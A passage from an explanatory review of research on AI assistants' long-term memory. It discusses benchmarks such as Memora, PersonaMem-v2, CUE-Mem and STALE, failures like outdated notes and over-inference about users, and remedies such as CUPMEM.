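For the models in standard mode, the average penalty shrank from 32.6 to 17.8 points. Uddin and colleagues explain that the longer histories no longer fit in the context window, so the oldest sessions drop out. If a user praised James Stewart in one of those sessions, the model will not recommend his films because of that praise. Facts that still hold, such as a budget set in the first week, are lost in the same way, and the scores before the penalty also fell.

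This explanation suits the quarterly histories better than the weekly ones. The published sessions run to roughly 300 words each, which implies about 60,000 tokens for a week and 800,000 for a quarter. A week should fit easily into the windows of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yet none of them scored above 28 for remembering. GPT-5.2's score fell only from 25.3 to 23.4 while the history grew thirteenfold. That would make sense if the model received about the same amount of recent text each time, but the paper does not state how much text each model was given. Alternatively, the models may have made poor use of the long input, as Qwen3-30B did in Zhou and colleagues' October study.

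### What went wrong in 75 answers

Uddin and colleagues also read 25 wrong answers for each of the three tasks, taken from the memory system that did best on that task. Outdated memory caused 16 of the 25 recommendation errors (64%), and retrieving only some of the user's preferences caused another seven (28%). One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system still suggested a historical biography.

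Partial retrieval caused 18 of the 25 errors (72%) in the remembering task. In one case, a user described a project's objectives and deadlines, then added collaborators and a risk assessment in later sessions. The system's project summary left out these additions.

All 25 reasoning errors involved partial retrieval. For instance, after a user had logged several expenses against a monthly budget, the system said only that spending was within budget and did not calculate the remaining amount.

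With 25 answers per task, these percentages are rough. The 64% comes from a single system, whose true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. The analysis also doesn't separate facts that never reached the notes from facts that the search failed to return. In the vague reply about the budget, the model may even have had all the figures but not added them up.

The scoring may partly explain why outdated memory doesn't appear among the causes of reasoning errors. In the published step-count example, all three criteria concern what the reply must contain. A system that used an old goal would fail them, but the penalty for outdated facts would not apply.

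### Finding every piece and adding them up

Retrieval is also often incomplete when the conversations are between real people. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko, 2026) uses REALTALK, a set of messages that pairs of people exchanged over 21 days. It includes 108 questions that need several messages to answer, about three on average. A search that matched on both shared words and similar meaning, followed by a reranker, returned every needed message for only 36 of the 108.

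They then tried a more thorough method. A language model broke each question into the pieces of evidence it required, searched for each piece, and chose ten messages to cover them all. For a question about whether someone behaves irresponsibly, for example, it would look for an unmet obligation and for conduct that affected others, since the word "irresponsible" may never appear. This method found all the required evidence for 38 questions, only two more than before, and required over 17 extra model calls per question.

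The failures occurred at two main points. For 45 questions, the search did not find all the needed messages. For another 22, it found them all, but the software dropped some when it cut the results to ten messages. A reranker that scores each message separately can fill the list with several messages about one purchase and leave no room for messages about others. Different wording was another obstacle, because 63.3% of the needed messages that contained text shared no meaningful word with the question.

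The judge accepted 89.5% of replies at least in part when the evidence was complete, and 71.4% when some was missing. Evidence may be easier to find for easier questions, so missing evidence may not explain the whole difference. The accepted replies included 35 abstentions, although the conversations may well have contained the answers. Only 32 of the 108 answers were fully correct.

Even when a model has all the evidence, it must still work out the answer. In *SAGE* (2026), a memory system retrieved every relevant passage for one question, but the model failed to reach the total of 17 + 5 + 1 = 23. Another system, described in *ETAMem* (2026), found all the evidence but still answered incorrectly on 14.8% of the questions in LongMemEval-S. On LoCoMo, by contrast, 60.4% of that system's errors involved missing or incomplete evidence.

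Counting also gets harder as the number of items grows. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) tested this with the activity logs of AI agents instead of conversations. On 20 logs that fit in the context window, accuracy on the same type of count fell from 100% to 80% as the average number of events rose from 14 to 53. A budget assistant would therefore do better to use ordinary code for the subtraction once it has found all the purchases.

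### Unequal comparisons and busy users

Memora's comparison between memory systems and plain models changes both the memory and the model that writes the answers. All six systems answered with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, while three of the four plain models were leading commercial models from late 2025. This makes the systems' lead in remembering more impressive, but their weak reasoning is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o-mini may have struggled with sums that GPT-5.2 could do from the same notes.

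Running GPT-4o-mini with the full history, or a memory system with GPT-5.2, would separate the two effects. The test also leaves out plain retrieval from the original conversations, which beat most memory systems on LongMemEval, so it is unclear whether the lead in remembering comes from writing notes or just from searching.

Uddin and colleagues say real use is at least as hard as Memora, because real users also contradict themselves and change without saying so. In that respect, Marta would be harder to follow than a Memora user. But the simulated users hold more than 20 separate conversations a day, most of them small talk with one fact mentioned near the end. Few people use an assistant like that, and someone who mentions purchases only when discussing money would be easier to track.

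### Later results

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SLICE-Mem*, ran the weekly questions again in October with Qwen3-30B writing every system's answers and a different judge. Three of the systems had also taken part in the April test:

| System | Remembering: April | October | Reasoning: April | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 71.8 | 62.7 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 20.6 | 30.0 | 10.7 |
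| Mem0 | 40.4 | 51.2 | 16.0 | 23.3 |

LangMem fell from the best reasoning score to nearly the worst, and its remembering score dropped by 50 points. A system's rank in a single study evidently depends heavily on the models and settings used with it. The low reasoning scores were more consistent than the rankings, with the five existing systems scoring between 10.0 and 25.3 in the October test.

The researchers' own system, SLICE-Mem, scored 43.3. A small classifier picks out the user's messages that seem worth keeping, and fixed grammatical rules shorten them while preserving most of the original wording. No language model rewrites the messages at this stage, so a detail such as a purchase is less likely to be lost in a summary. However, the system had some advantages, because its classifier was trained partly on Memora's quarterly data, which covers the same ten users, and the researchers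 chose its threshold using the same weekly questions they reported results on.

Varying that threshold tested more directly how missing facts affect each task. When SLICE-Mem kept 13.3% of the users' messages instead of 28.1%, its reasoning score fell from 46.7 to 32.7. Its remembering score fell from 50.3 to 45.2, while its recommending score hardly changed (48.7 and 48.4). Missing facts did the most harm when the answer depended on having all of them, as in Marta's budget. The comparison uses one run per setting, but repeating the chosen setting changed its overall score by about two points, much less than the 14-point drop in reasoning.

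*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted Memora to a team of AI agents in which one leaves, the others change the shared information, and the first returns. The tests used three newer models, Qwen3.5-122B, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper's own method averaged FAMA scores of 40.1 to 42.8, slightly below the 42.1 to 44.7 of its reimplementation of MemTX, an existing method. These scores can't be compared directly with the April ones because the task is different, but the problem clearly persists in newer models.

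Restarting the returning agent with an empty memory gave the highest overall accuracy, about 72% with all three models. This strategy avoided at least 95% of the outdated information but supplied no more than 43% of the information that was still true. Overall accuracy favours a near-empty memory, as HaluMem's resistance score did.

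## Inferring what users never state: PersonaMem-v2 and CUE-Mem

Memora leaves out facts that users only imply, such as Marta's care for her father. An assistant must infer these from remarks about other things, and it may be wrong.

### Three remarks and one conclusion

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory from inference. A memory is a fact the software extracts from the user's messages, word for word or in paraphrase. An inference is an unstated conclusion that the model draws from the messages with the help of general knowledge. In their example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave from her manager. The request can become a memory. Anything the model concludes from it about her health, her job or her relationship with the manager is an inference.

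The inference about Alice needs only one message, but the one about Marta needs three from separate sessions: the daily drive, the tablets and the grab rail. Each could be explained another way. She might drive over to walk his dog, a nurse might ask about tablets for work, and the rail might be for her own bathroom.

Suppose that one user in ten looks after a parent, and that carers are four times as likely as other users to make the first remark, three times as likely to make the second and five times as likely to make the third. If the remarks are otherwise independent, the odds that Marta is a carer are

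(1/9) × 4 × 3 × 5 = 60/9

or a probability of 87%. On its own, each remark would give only 31%, 25% or 36%. The figures are invented, but they show why software that judges every message separately and discards weak evidence would never reach the conclusion. They also leave about one chance in eight that it is false.

### Preferences hidden in ordinary requests

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, tested inference on 1,000 simulated users with more than 20,000 preferences in total. GPT-5 turned each preference into a short conversation about something else. A user might ask for help polishing an email that reveals their eating habits. The conversations total 32,000 tokens per user, or 128,000 in a longer version that adds coding and mathematics. Some conversations contain other people's preferences, requests to forget something, or private details such as phone numbers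 that the assistant should not use.

The model receives a new request after the history. In the multiple-choice version, all four replies are reasonable but only one suits this user, so guessing would score 25%. In the open version, the model writes its own reply, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether it reflects the user's preference.

The researchers tested six OpenAI models from 2025. They summarise the accuracy as 37–48%, though they also give a range of 40–55% for the GPT-5 models. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% on multiple choice and 46.2% on open replies. Removing the coding and mathematics did not noticeably help, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is reasoning, not the length of the history. But a model can easily ignore algebra when looking for a user's food preferences. The main experiments also never gave a model only the conversation containing the clue, which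 would have shown whether it missed the clue or failed to apply it.

Accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit a stereotype of the user, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that contradicted the stereotype. Models that guess partly from a user's job or background would produce this pattern. When the history contained someone else's preference, accuracy fell to 17.5%, although it varied widely between models. That is below chance for multiple choice, so the models probably often attributed a friend's or relative's taste to the user.

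Each question in PersonaMem-v2 centres on one preference and the conversation that reveals it, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can infer preferences that users reveal indirectly. It is a weaker test of whether a model can combine remarks as different as Marta's three. GPT-5 also generated the ways its simulated users reveal themselves, whereas the successor, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), draws on anonymised records of real activity.

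### Training a small model to infer

Jiang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 18,000 questions about other simulated users. They first trained it on examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. It scored 53.8% on multiple choice and 56.0% on open replies, well above the much larger GPT-5-Chat.

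They also trained a version that writes notes. It reads the history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and rewrites a single memory after each one:

Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁),  y = f(M_T, q)

Here f is the model, Cᵢ is the current chunk, Mᵢ₋₁ is the memory so far, and M_T is the final memory, from which the model answers question q. The memory can't exceed 2,048 tokens, and Marta's daily drive would have to remain in it through two rewrites before the grab rail made that detail significant. Training encourages the model to keep such details because the reward for a correct answer also counts towards every earlier rewrite.

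This version scored 55.2% and 60.7%, slightly better than the one that read the full history. Most memory systems in earlier tests scored lower than the original text, so training a model to write notes seems to help. This version answers from one-sixteenth of the text, but it must still read the whole history once to write the memory.

The comparison with GPT-5-Chat gives the trained models an advantage. GPT-5 generated both the training and the test conversations, so a trained model could learn how GPT-5 typically hides a preference in them. For open replies, the same kind of judge supplied both the training rewards and the final grades. The multiple-choice gain doesn't depend on the judge, but it could still reflect familiarity with the data.

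### Why similarity search misses the clue

If Marta asks in June about a week's walking in Portugal, a similarity search will return sessions about holidays, flights and boots. The sessions about her father's tablets and grab rail matter more, because someone would have to look after him while she is away, but they share almost no wording with her question.

In *Toward Multi-Session Personalized Conversation*, Li, Bantupalli and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with ImplexConv, a dataset of 2,500 conversation histories of about 100 sessions each. Supportive clues back up something about the user. For example, someone who complains that a newsletter section takes forever to draft probably shares facts on a blog. Opposed clues rule something out, as when a user who enjoys sport mentions a broken leg. The table gives retrieval scores (F1), which combine how much of the needed text a search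 found with how much of the returned text was needed.

| Data | Similarity search over summaries | TaciTree |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation Chronicles | 38.4% | 37.7% |
| LoCoMo | 26.8% | 16.6% |
| ImplexConv, supportive | 12.7% | 55.2% |
| ImplexConv, opposed | 5.6% | 14.8% |

The drop on ImplexConv is partly a result of how the dataset was built. Li and colleagues kept only clues with low similarity to the trait they pointed to, then added distracting sessions that resembled the question more than the clue did. The scores measure performance when a clue is worded very differently from the question, but not how often this occurs in real conversations.

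TaciTree, the researchers' own method, groups related facts, summarises each group, then does the same with the summaries. A language model reads the top level, picks the branches that might be relevant to the question and works down. Because the model judges relevance by reasoning, it can choose a branch about a leg injury for a question about sport. TaciTree did worse than ordinary search on LoCoMo, so it isn't a general replacement for it.

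Finding the clue did not guarantee a correct answer. On the supportive questions, TaciTree more than quadrupled the retrieval score but raised correct answers only from 63.4% to 70.8%, while using the full history gave 78.7%. These are yes-or-no questions, so guesses will often be right. On the opposed questions, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, answered 5.0% correctly with the full history and 29.7% with TaciTree's summaries.

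*PGMem* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) stores inferred traits as separate notes and links them to the events they were inferred from. Its search starts from notes that resemble the question, then follows the links to evidence that doesn't resemble it. On ImplexConv's opposed questions, the tiny model Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.33 out of 4 with PGMem, which is still low but higher than the 1.03 it scored with the best existing memory system.

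### Photographs and background sound

People also reveal things about themselves in the background of photographs and voice recordings. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around such cues. Its 20 simulated users hold 648 sessions in Chinese, share 496 images and send 2,228 audio clips. Explicit evidence can be a written or spoken statement or the main subject of a photograph. Implicit evidence appears only at the edge of images or in background noise. For example, one user's succulents keep appearing on a windowsill while the conversation is about a pet, and another user talks about curtains in recordings that contain the sounds of chopping and frying. Each implicit preference comes up in at least three planned events, usually spread over most of a year.

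There are 2,674 multiple-choice questions of four types:

- Entity recall asks about a particular person, pet or object, such as which magazine belongs to the user.
- Long pattern asks about a habit or taste that shows across several sessions.
- Personalised recommendation asks for a new suggestion that suits the user.
- Answer refusal asks about something the history does not establish, and the right choice is to say so.

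Hu, Zhao and colleagues tested seven ways of supplying the history, with other models first describing the images and sounds in text. These are the average scores for the first three question types:

| Method | Qwen3.6-35B: explicit | Implicit | GPT-5.4-mini: explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 30.0% | 25.7% | 29.3% | 27.7% |
| Full history | 76.9% | 38.3% | 72.4% | 37.5% |
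| Plain retrieval | 72.2% | 33.7% | 70.4% | 38.4% |
| Generative Agents | 49.9% | 29.5% | 56.4% | 37.2% |
| Reflexion | 76.8% | 38.3% | 74.8% | 41.9% |
| MemGPT | 76.9% | 38.5% | 71.1% | 38.1% |
| A-Mem | 67.6% | 32.2% | 74.2% | 41.6% |
| MemoryOS | 32.3% | 22.1% | 34.9% | 30.3% |
| Written descriptions of the cues | 85.0% | 80.8% | 83.4% | 78.4% |

When the evidence was implicit, no method scored more than about 14 points above the same model with no history. The last row shows that the questions are answerable once someone states the right cues explicitly.

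### Noticing, storing and connecting

Brief image captions left out many cues before any memory system saw them. One caption listed the colour samples and pen in a photograph but omitted the magazine at the edge of the desk, and Qwen guessed wrongly which magazine was the user's. Qwen answered correctly when given a detailed caption that included the magazine's title. Detailed captions raised the average implicit score on image-dependent questions from 26.9% to 46.4%.

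For sound, the implicit score rose from 40.1% to 51.0% when the model received separate descriptions of the speech and the background. But the researchers described the background from its original track, before mixing it with the voice, and a real voice message has no separate background track. When Gemini 3.1 Pro described the mixed recording instead, scores on implicit long-pattern questions rose only from 33.0% to 33.7%. In one clip, it reported no obvious background sound although someone was chopping vegetables.

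People overlook such cues too. Participants who went through the original images and recordings answered 54.2% of the implicit questions correctly, compared with 87.9% when they received only the relevant evidence. Others who read the whole history as text scored 82.8%, perhaps because the text spelled out what is easy to miss in a picture.

Even when a cue reaches the text, software can lose it during storage or search. MemoryOS started from the same captions as the other methods, yet with Qwen it scored lower on implicit questions than the no-history condition. It also lost most of the explicit evidence, so the problem wasn't limited to implicit cues. In a separate test that searched the original images and sounds directly, the top ten results contained 37.3% of the explicit evidence and only 17.7% of the implicit evidence.

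Failure to connect cues is harder to isolate. The high scores in the table's last row suggest that models can combine cues once the cues are described in words. However, the researchers generated the images and sounds from those descriptions, which state the target information so clearly that little may be left to infer. When Qwen3-Omni, which can process images and sound itself, received the right sessions in their original form, it correctly answered 53.5% of implicit long-pattern questions, while people correctly answered 95.3%. Part of that gap must come from failing to notice cues, since a model that overlooks the plant in two of three photographs has nothing to connect.

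Hu, Zhao and colleagues treat failure to link sessions as a separate error but do not count how often it happened. Their cues tend to repeat; for example, the sound of frying occurs in several recordings. Marta's remarks are harder to combine because each is about something different.

### Guesses stored as facts

An assistant that looks harder for hints will also find meaningless ones. In CUE-Mem, replacing brief captions with detailed ones lowered correct refusals on implicit questions from 82.0% to 67.6%. One such question is how a user cooks for gatherings of friends. Her recordings suggest that she stir-fries at home, but she has never mentioned cooking for friends, so the question can't be answered from her history. PersonaMem-v2's multiple-choice questions would not expose this fault, because one of the four replies always suits the user and guessing carries no penalty.

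In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured over-inference, or claims about a user that go beyond the evidence. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 simulated users and set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Claude Opus 4.7 then sorted 143,616 claims into four groups: restated facts, reasonable inferences one step beyond a fact, stereotypes, and claims with no basis. Stereotypes and baseless claims together made up 35.1% of claims from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38.5% from GPT-5.5 and 48.7% from Qwen3-8B. On a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with Claude 95% of the time about which were over-inferences.

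The tasks partly explain these rates. Nobody can describe an apartment from three facts about its owner's job and hobbies, so the request encourages models to invent details. Over-inference reached 59% on the most imaginative task. The lowest rate is a better guide to everyday requests, but even on that task, 27% of claims lacked support.

A stored guess can also distort how a model reads later remarks. If the assistant concludes from the crushed tablets that Marta's father has dementia and saves this as a fact, it may treat her later remark that he forgot her birthday as confirmation. In a trial with only two simulated users, Sun and colleagues found that nine of the 12 models added inferred attributes at a steady rate over eight rounds of conversation, roughly 5 to 15 per round. The five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of earlier ones. The prompt told the models to preserve existing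 attributes, so they would probably revise them more often without that instruction.

One remedy is to store the evidence with the conclusion. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write notes that each contain a claim, its evidence, the situations it applies to and whether it still holds. Marta's note could read "probably looks after her father", followed by the three remarks. The answering model would then receive the claim along with the little evidence for it, and Marta could see where the claim came from. But the researchers checked the format of the notes in the training examples, not whether they were true, so the model could learn to cite evidence that doesn't support the claim.

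PGMem uses its links to give each note a validity score:

validity = (S + α) / (S + C + 2α)

S is the number of retrieved notes that support it, C is the number that contradict it, and α is a constant that keeps the score moderate when there are few of either. If α is 1, Marta's three remarks give her note a score of 0.80, while a single remark would give it 0.67. The formula counts evidence without weighing it, so one passing comment produces nearly as high a score as three.

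### How users react to inferences

Even a correct inference may be unwelcome. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. Each participant rated about 12 inferences. They picked half of these themselves, and the software selected the other half for being especially sensitive.

Participants were more curious than upset, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. They rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate. Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising.

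Some of the discomfort came from errors. The software mistook a detail in a job advert that one participant had pasted into a chat for a fact about that person, and it treated another participant's single request as a habit. In 15 cases, the inference was accurate but the participant did not want it brought up. One of these inferences was about legal records connected with gender identity. Participants also rated 23 accurate inferences as not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

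Participants wanted to correct false inferences, keep some true ones from being used elsewhere, and let others expire when a task was over. They were fairly comfortable with the AI company using inferences to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less so with advertisers (2.58) or outside tools that act for the user (2.34) using them. They most resisted inferences about relationships, which would include Marta's care for her father. Monteiro and colleagues recommend showing users each new inference with the messages behind it, so that they can accept or reject it before the assistant relies on it, but acknowledge that frequent requests for approval could become a burden.

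The study had few participants, most of them young and familiar with AI. The inferences came from the researchers' software, so they may differ from ChatGPT's own. The researchers also asked participants which controls they wanted without giving them any to try, so the study can't show whether someone like Marta would keep checking the list after the first week.

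## Recognising that an old fact no longer holds: STALE

When the assistant works out that Marta looks after her father, it adds a fact to what it knows. Her August message about the school job instead requires it to recognise that its note about her night shifts is stale. Chao and colleagues released STALE in May 2026 to test such cases. The best existing model answered 55.2% of questions correctly, and it did far worse on questions worded as if the old fact were still true.

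### A broken leg and a ride to work

In the paper's main example, a user says they enjoy riding a bike to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user has broken a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover, without mentioning cycling or the commute. If the user then asks for a commute plan for the week, an assistant that relies on the first message will suggest cycling.

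Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. Let a be some attribute of the user, such as how they commute, and let v_o(a) be a belief about it that an old message m_o supports. Let m_n be the new message and K general knowledge of the world. Then:

1. m_n ⊨_K ¬v_o(a), meaning that the new message, together with general knowledge, implies that the old belief is false.
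2. No message after m_o, including m_n itself, explicitly withdraws the belief.

"I no longer cycle" would break the second condition, since it announces the change, as Memora's users do.

Implicit conflicts come in two types. In a same-attribute conflict, both messages concern one attribute, as with the Seattle user who sets up utilities in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the new message changes one attribute, which in turn changes another, as when a broken leg affects the user's health and therefore their commute. The distinction depends on how finely one divides the user's information into attributes. Marta's August message is a same-attribute conflict if her job and working hours count as one attribute, and a propagated conflict if they count as two.

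### Whether the old belief is really false

The paper's other example of a propagated conflict is less convincing. A user who has got used to Portland's pace of life later finds a bark scorpion in a boot and blames the relentless dry heat for driving it indoors. Chao and colleagues conclude that the belief about living in Portland no longer holds. But someone on a long visit to Arizona could write the same message and then return home to Portland. The message makes a move likely but doesn't imply one, so the example doesn't meet the first condition.

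The Portland case also differs from the cycling case because the reader has to infer a cause from its effect. A broken leg causes someone to stop cycling, whereas being in desert heat is a possible result of having moved away from Portland, and a holiday would explain it equally well.

Other cases in the paper give stronger evidence that an old fact no longer holds. One user keeps two evenings a week free for friends, then starts a night-shift rotation that usually leaves only one evening free, so the old routine can't fit the new schedule. Another user used to insulate the windows against coastal damp and now sweeps red grit off stucco and checks the drip irrigation on agave plants. People rarely maintain a garden on holiday, so a move is a better guess here than in the scorpion case, though the user could own two homes.

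The researchers reviewed every case by hand and rejected pairs linked only by loose association. The scoring leaves some room for doubt. When a question asks directly whether the user still lives in Portland, a reply passes if it recognises that this may no longer be true. When the user asks for advice, the judge fails replies that are too generic. A model that asked "Are you still in Portland?" before giving advice could therefore fail, although Marta would probably prefer that question to advice for the wrong city. Some of the low scores on propagated conflicts may reflect sensible caution.

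### Three questions about each change

STALE has 400 cases, 200 of each type. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus generated the old messages, GPT-5.2 the conflicting ones and Gemini 3.1 Pro the questions. Language models then expanded each pair of messages into two sessions and placed them among 48 unrelated ones from LongMemEval, for about 152,000 tokens in total. A filter removed sessions that might also update the fact, which keeps the cause of each conflict clear. However, because the unrelated sessions come from LongMemEval, most of a user's history effectively belongs to other people.

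Each case has three questions, which makes 1,200 in all. For a cyclist with a leg in plaster, they are:

- A direct question (the paper calls this state resolution): does the user still commute by bike?
- A presupposing question (premise resistance): since the user enjoys the ride, which scenic route could they take to work tomorrow?
- An unprompted question (implicit policy adaptation): the user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and wants to know the best way to get there. It mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

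These are the shares of correct answers for a selection of systems, with 200 answers behind each figure except the overall score:

| System | Direct: same attribute | Direct: propagated | Presupposing: same attribute | Presupposing: propagated | Unprompted: same attribute | Unprompted: propagated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
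| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 10.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| CUPMEM | 91.0% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% | 68.0% |

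The plain models received the full history, or as much of it as fitted, while the memory systems used their own notes. CUPMEM is the researchers' own prototype.

Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the old fact as outdated in 92% of same-attribute cases, yet it accepted the same fact in most of the questions that presupposed it. The wording of the questions explains part of this gap. "Does the user still cycle?" suggests that something may have changed, which prompts the model to check, whereas a request for a scenic route does not.

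The questions that presuppose the outdated fact also refer to "the user" in the third person, as if a colleague or another program had asked them. If Marta herself asked in October, "Since I work nights, when should I exercise?", her question would be the newest evidence about her shifts, and an assistant would have good reason to believe it over an inference from August. The near-zero scores therefore matter most when the outdated premise comes from another source, such as a calendar app or an AI agent working from old notes.

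Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the existing systems, but it had also generated the questions, and a smaller Gemini model, 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the result, since Flash-Lite itself scored only 22.4%. Human graders agreed with Flash-Lite on 95.8% of 240 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Flash-Lite accepted only two of the 133 answers they considered wrong, but rejected seven of the 42 unprompted answers they considered right, so the true scores for unprompted answers may be slightly higher.

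### Evidence retrieved and then ignored

LightMem was the only one of the five existing memory systems to beat plain GPT-4o-mini, the model that all five used to generate answers. Chao and colleagues looked at the 20 memories it retrieved for each question:

| | Direct | Presupposing | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence retrieved | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Old evidence ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
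| New evidence ranked first | 5.2% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers when new evidence was retrieved | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

Better search would have helped LightMem little. If it had always found the new evidence but still made mistakes at the same rate, it would have answered 44% of the direct questions correctly, 21% of the unprompted ones and 1% of the presupposing ones.

LightMem's errors began when it stored new information. It compared each new message with the three most closely related entries in its notes. The old fact was among them in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update, about eight of 242. Both versions stayed in the notes, with nothing to show which was current.

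One user in the data moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem said so when asked directly, but when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it supplied them. In that search, the old Seattle note ranked first and the highest-ranked note about Austin came tenth.

The failures come partly from the answering model. Plain GPT-4o-mini failed all 400 presupposing questions, even though its context always included the two relevant sessions. The researchers removed only some unrelated sessions, because the whole history did not fit into its context window.

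Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of showing a model an old fact alongside its replacement. For each of 74 questions about facts with an older and a newer version, they gave the model four numbered statements and told it that higher numbers replace lower ones. The model first saw the new version with three unrelated statements. When the old version took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 new errors across the two models repeated the old version.

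The facts in this experiment were often false in the real world. One pair first names the real author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, Pierre Beaumarchais, and then replaces him with Thomas Kyd. A model's general knowledge would bias it towards Beaumarchais, but the model has no such knowledge of where Marta works, so the effect might be weaker for personal facts. On the other hand, these models had an explicit rule for choosing between the versions, while STALE's models had to detect the conflict themselves.

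### What the models attended to

Chao and colleagues also examined attention in two Qwen3.5 models. Attention weights determine how much each word draws on earlier words as the model processes a text. The researchers measured how much weight the question gave to the session with the new evidence and to the session with the old evidence, then took the ratio:

r = attention from question to new session ÷ attention from question to old session

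The ratio tended to be higher for correct answers to unprompted questions, especially in the middle layers. Attention from the new session to the old one was hardly higher than to an unrelated neighbouring session, so there was little sign that the models connected the new and old sessions before the question was asked.

This is a correlation from at most 20 cases per group, and the researchers present it as one. A plainer new message could both attract more attention and be easier to understand. Testing whether attention makes the difference would require altering the attention and seeing if the answers changed. The analysis also leaves out the presupposing questions, because the models got too few of them right.

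### CUPMEM

The researchers' remedy, CUPMEM, settles which facts are current when a message arrives, before anyone asks a question. It files each memory under one of ten areas of life, such as health or transport, and then under a more specific slot. Some slots hold one current value, such as the usual way of commuting, and others hold several, such as physical limitations. With the cyclist, it works like this:

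1. From the message about the broken leg, the software extracts a candidate update for the health area, along with the words that support it.
2. It compares the candidate with existing notes in the same slot, and adds, refines or replaces a note as needed.
3. It gathers older notes that the injury might affect elsewhere.
4. A language model decides whether each of those notes still holds, has gone stale or needs replacing. If the old value is unsafe but the new one is unclear, the software marks the slot as unknown.
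5. When a question arrives, the software identifies what it presupposes and checks that against the notes. A stale premise is blocked, and the model answers from active notes only.

The third step is what lets an injury reach a commute. The notes under review are

R = R_direct ∪ R_affected ∪ R_global

where R_direct contains notes in the areas that the message touches, R_affected contains notes in areas that common sense links to them, and R_global is a limited search of everything else. Ordinary search would have little reason to connect basketball with bike gear, whereas a rule that health affects transport leads straight to the old note.

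With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct and presupposing questions. On unprompted questions, CUPMEM scored 32% for same-attribute conflicts and 43% for propagated ones, far above plain GPT-4o-mini but below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. A presupposing question mentions the fact that needs checking, but with an unprompted question, such as one about getting to the office, the software has to work out that the leg matters, and then a small model has to plan around it.

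A stronger model appears to help with this. When Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 propagated conflicts, it scored 80.6% overall and 75% on unprompted questions. As with Memora, they rewrote the cases for an agent rejoining a team, so the scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. In the same setting, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% without any special treatment of stale facts, well above the 46% that the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on propagated conflicts in May, which suggests that the new version of the task is easier.

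CUPMEM is also expensive. It used about two million tokens per episode in that experiment, and in the original study it cost $0.37 per case, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

### Checking the answer before sending it

Another approach inspects the reply without changing the notes. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) ran all 400 cases with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, using retrieval. It scored 39.5% overall. For the two types of conflict, it scored 21.5% and 12.5% on presupposing questions, and 63.5% and 49.0% on unprompted questions. The unprompted scores were not far behind those of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

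Claude had less information than Gemini because it received short extracts instead of the full history, and the search found both the old and the new statement in only 58% of cases. In a small development sample, an ordinary search for passages resembling the question found both in 12.5% of cases. Several steps raised this to 70.8%, including reserving space for any message that reported a change in the user's life, regardless of the question.

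Sun and He then added software that reviews a draft reply and repairs it. Reviewing only what the draft contains works badly on unprompted questions. GPT-5.5 found the outdated assumption in 88% of drafts answering direct questions and 100% of those answering presupposing questions, but only 38% for unprompted ones. For example, an assistant may recommend an eleven o'clock gym class to Marta without mentioning night shifts, so the draft contains no false statement to catch.

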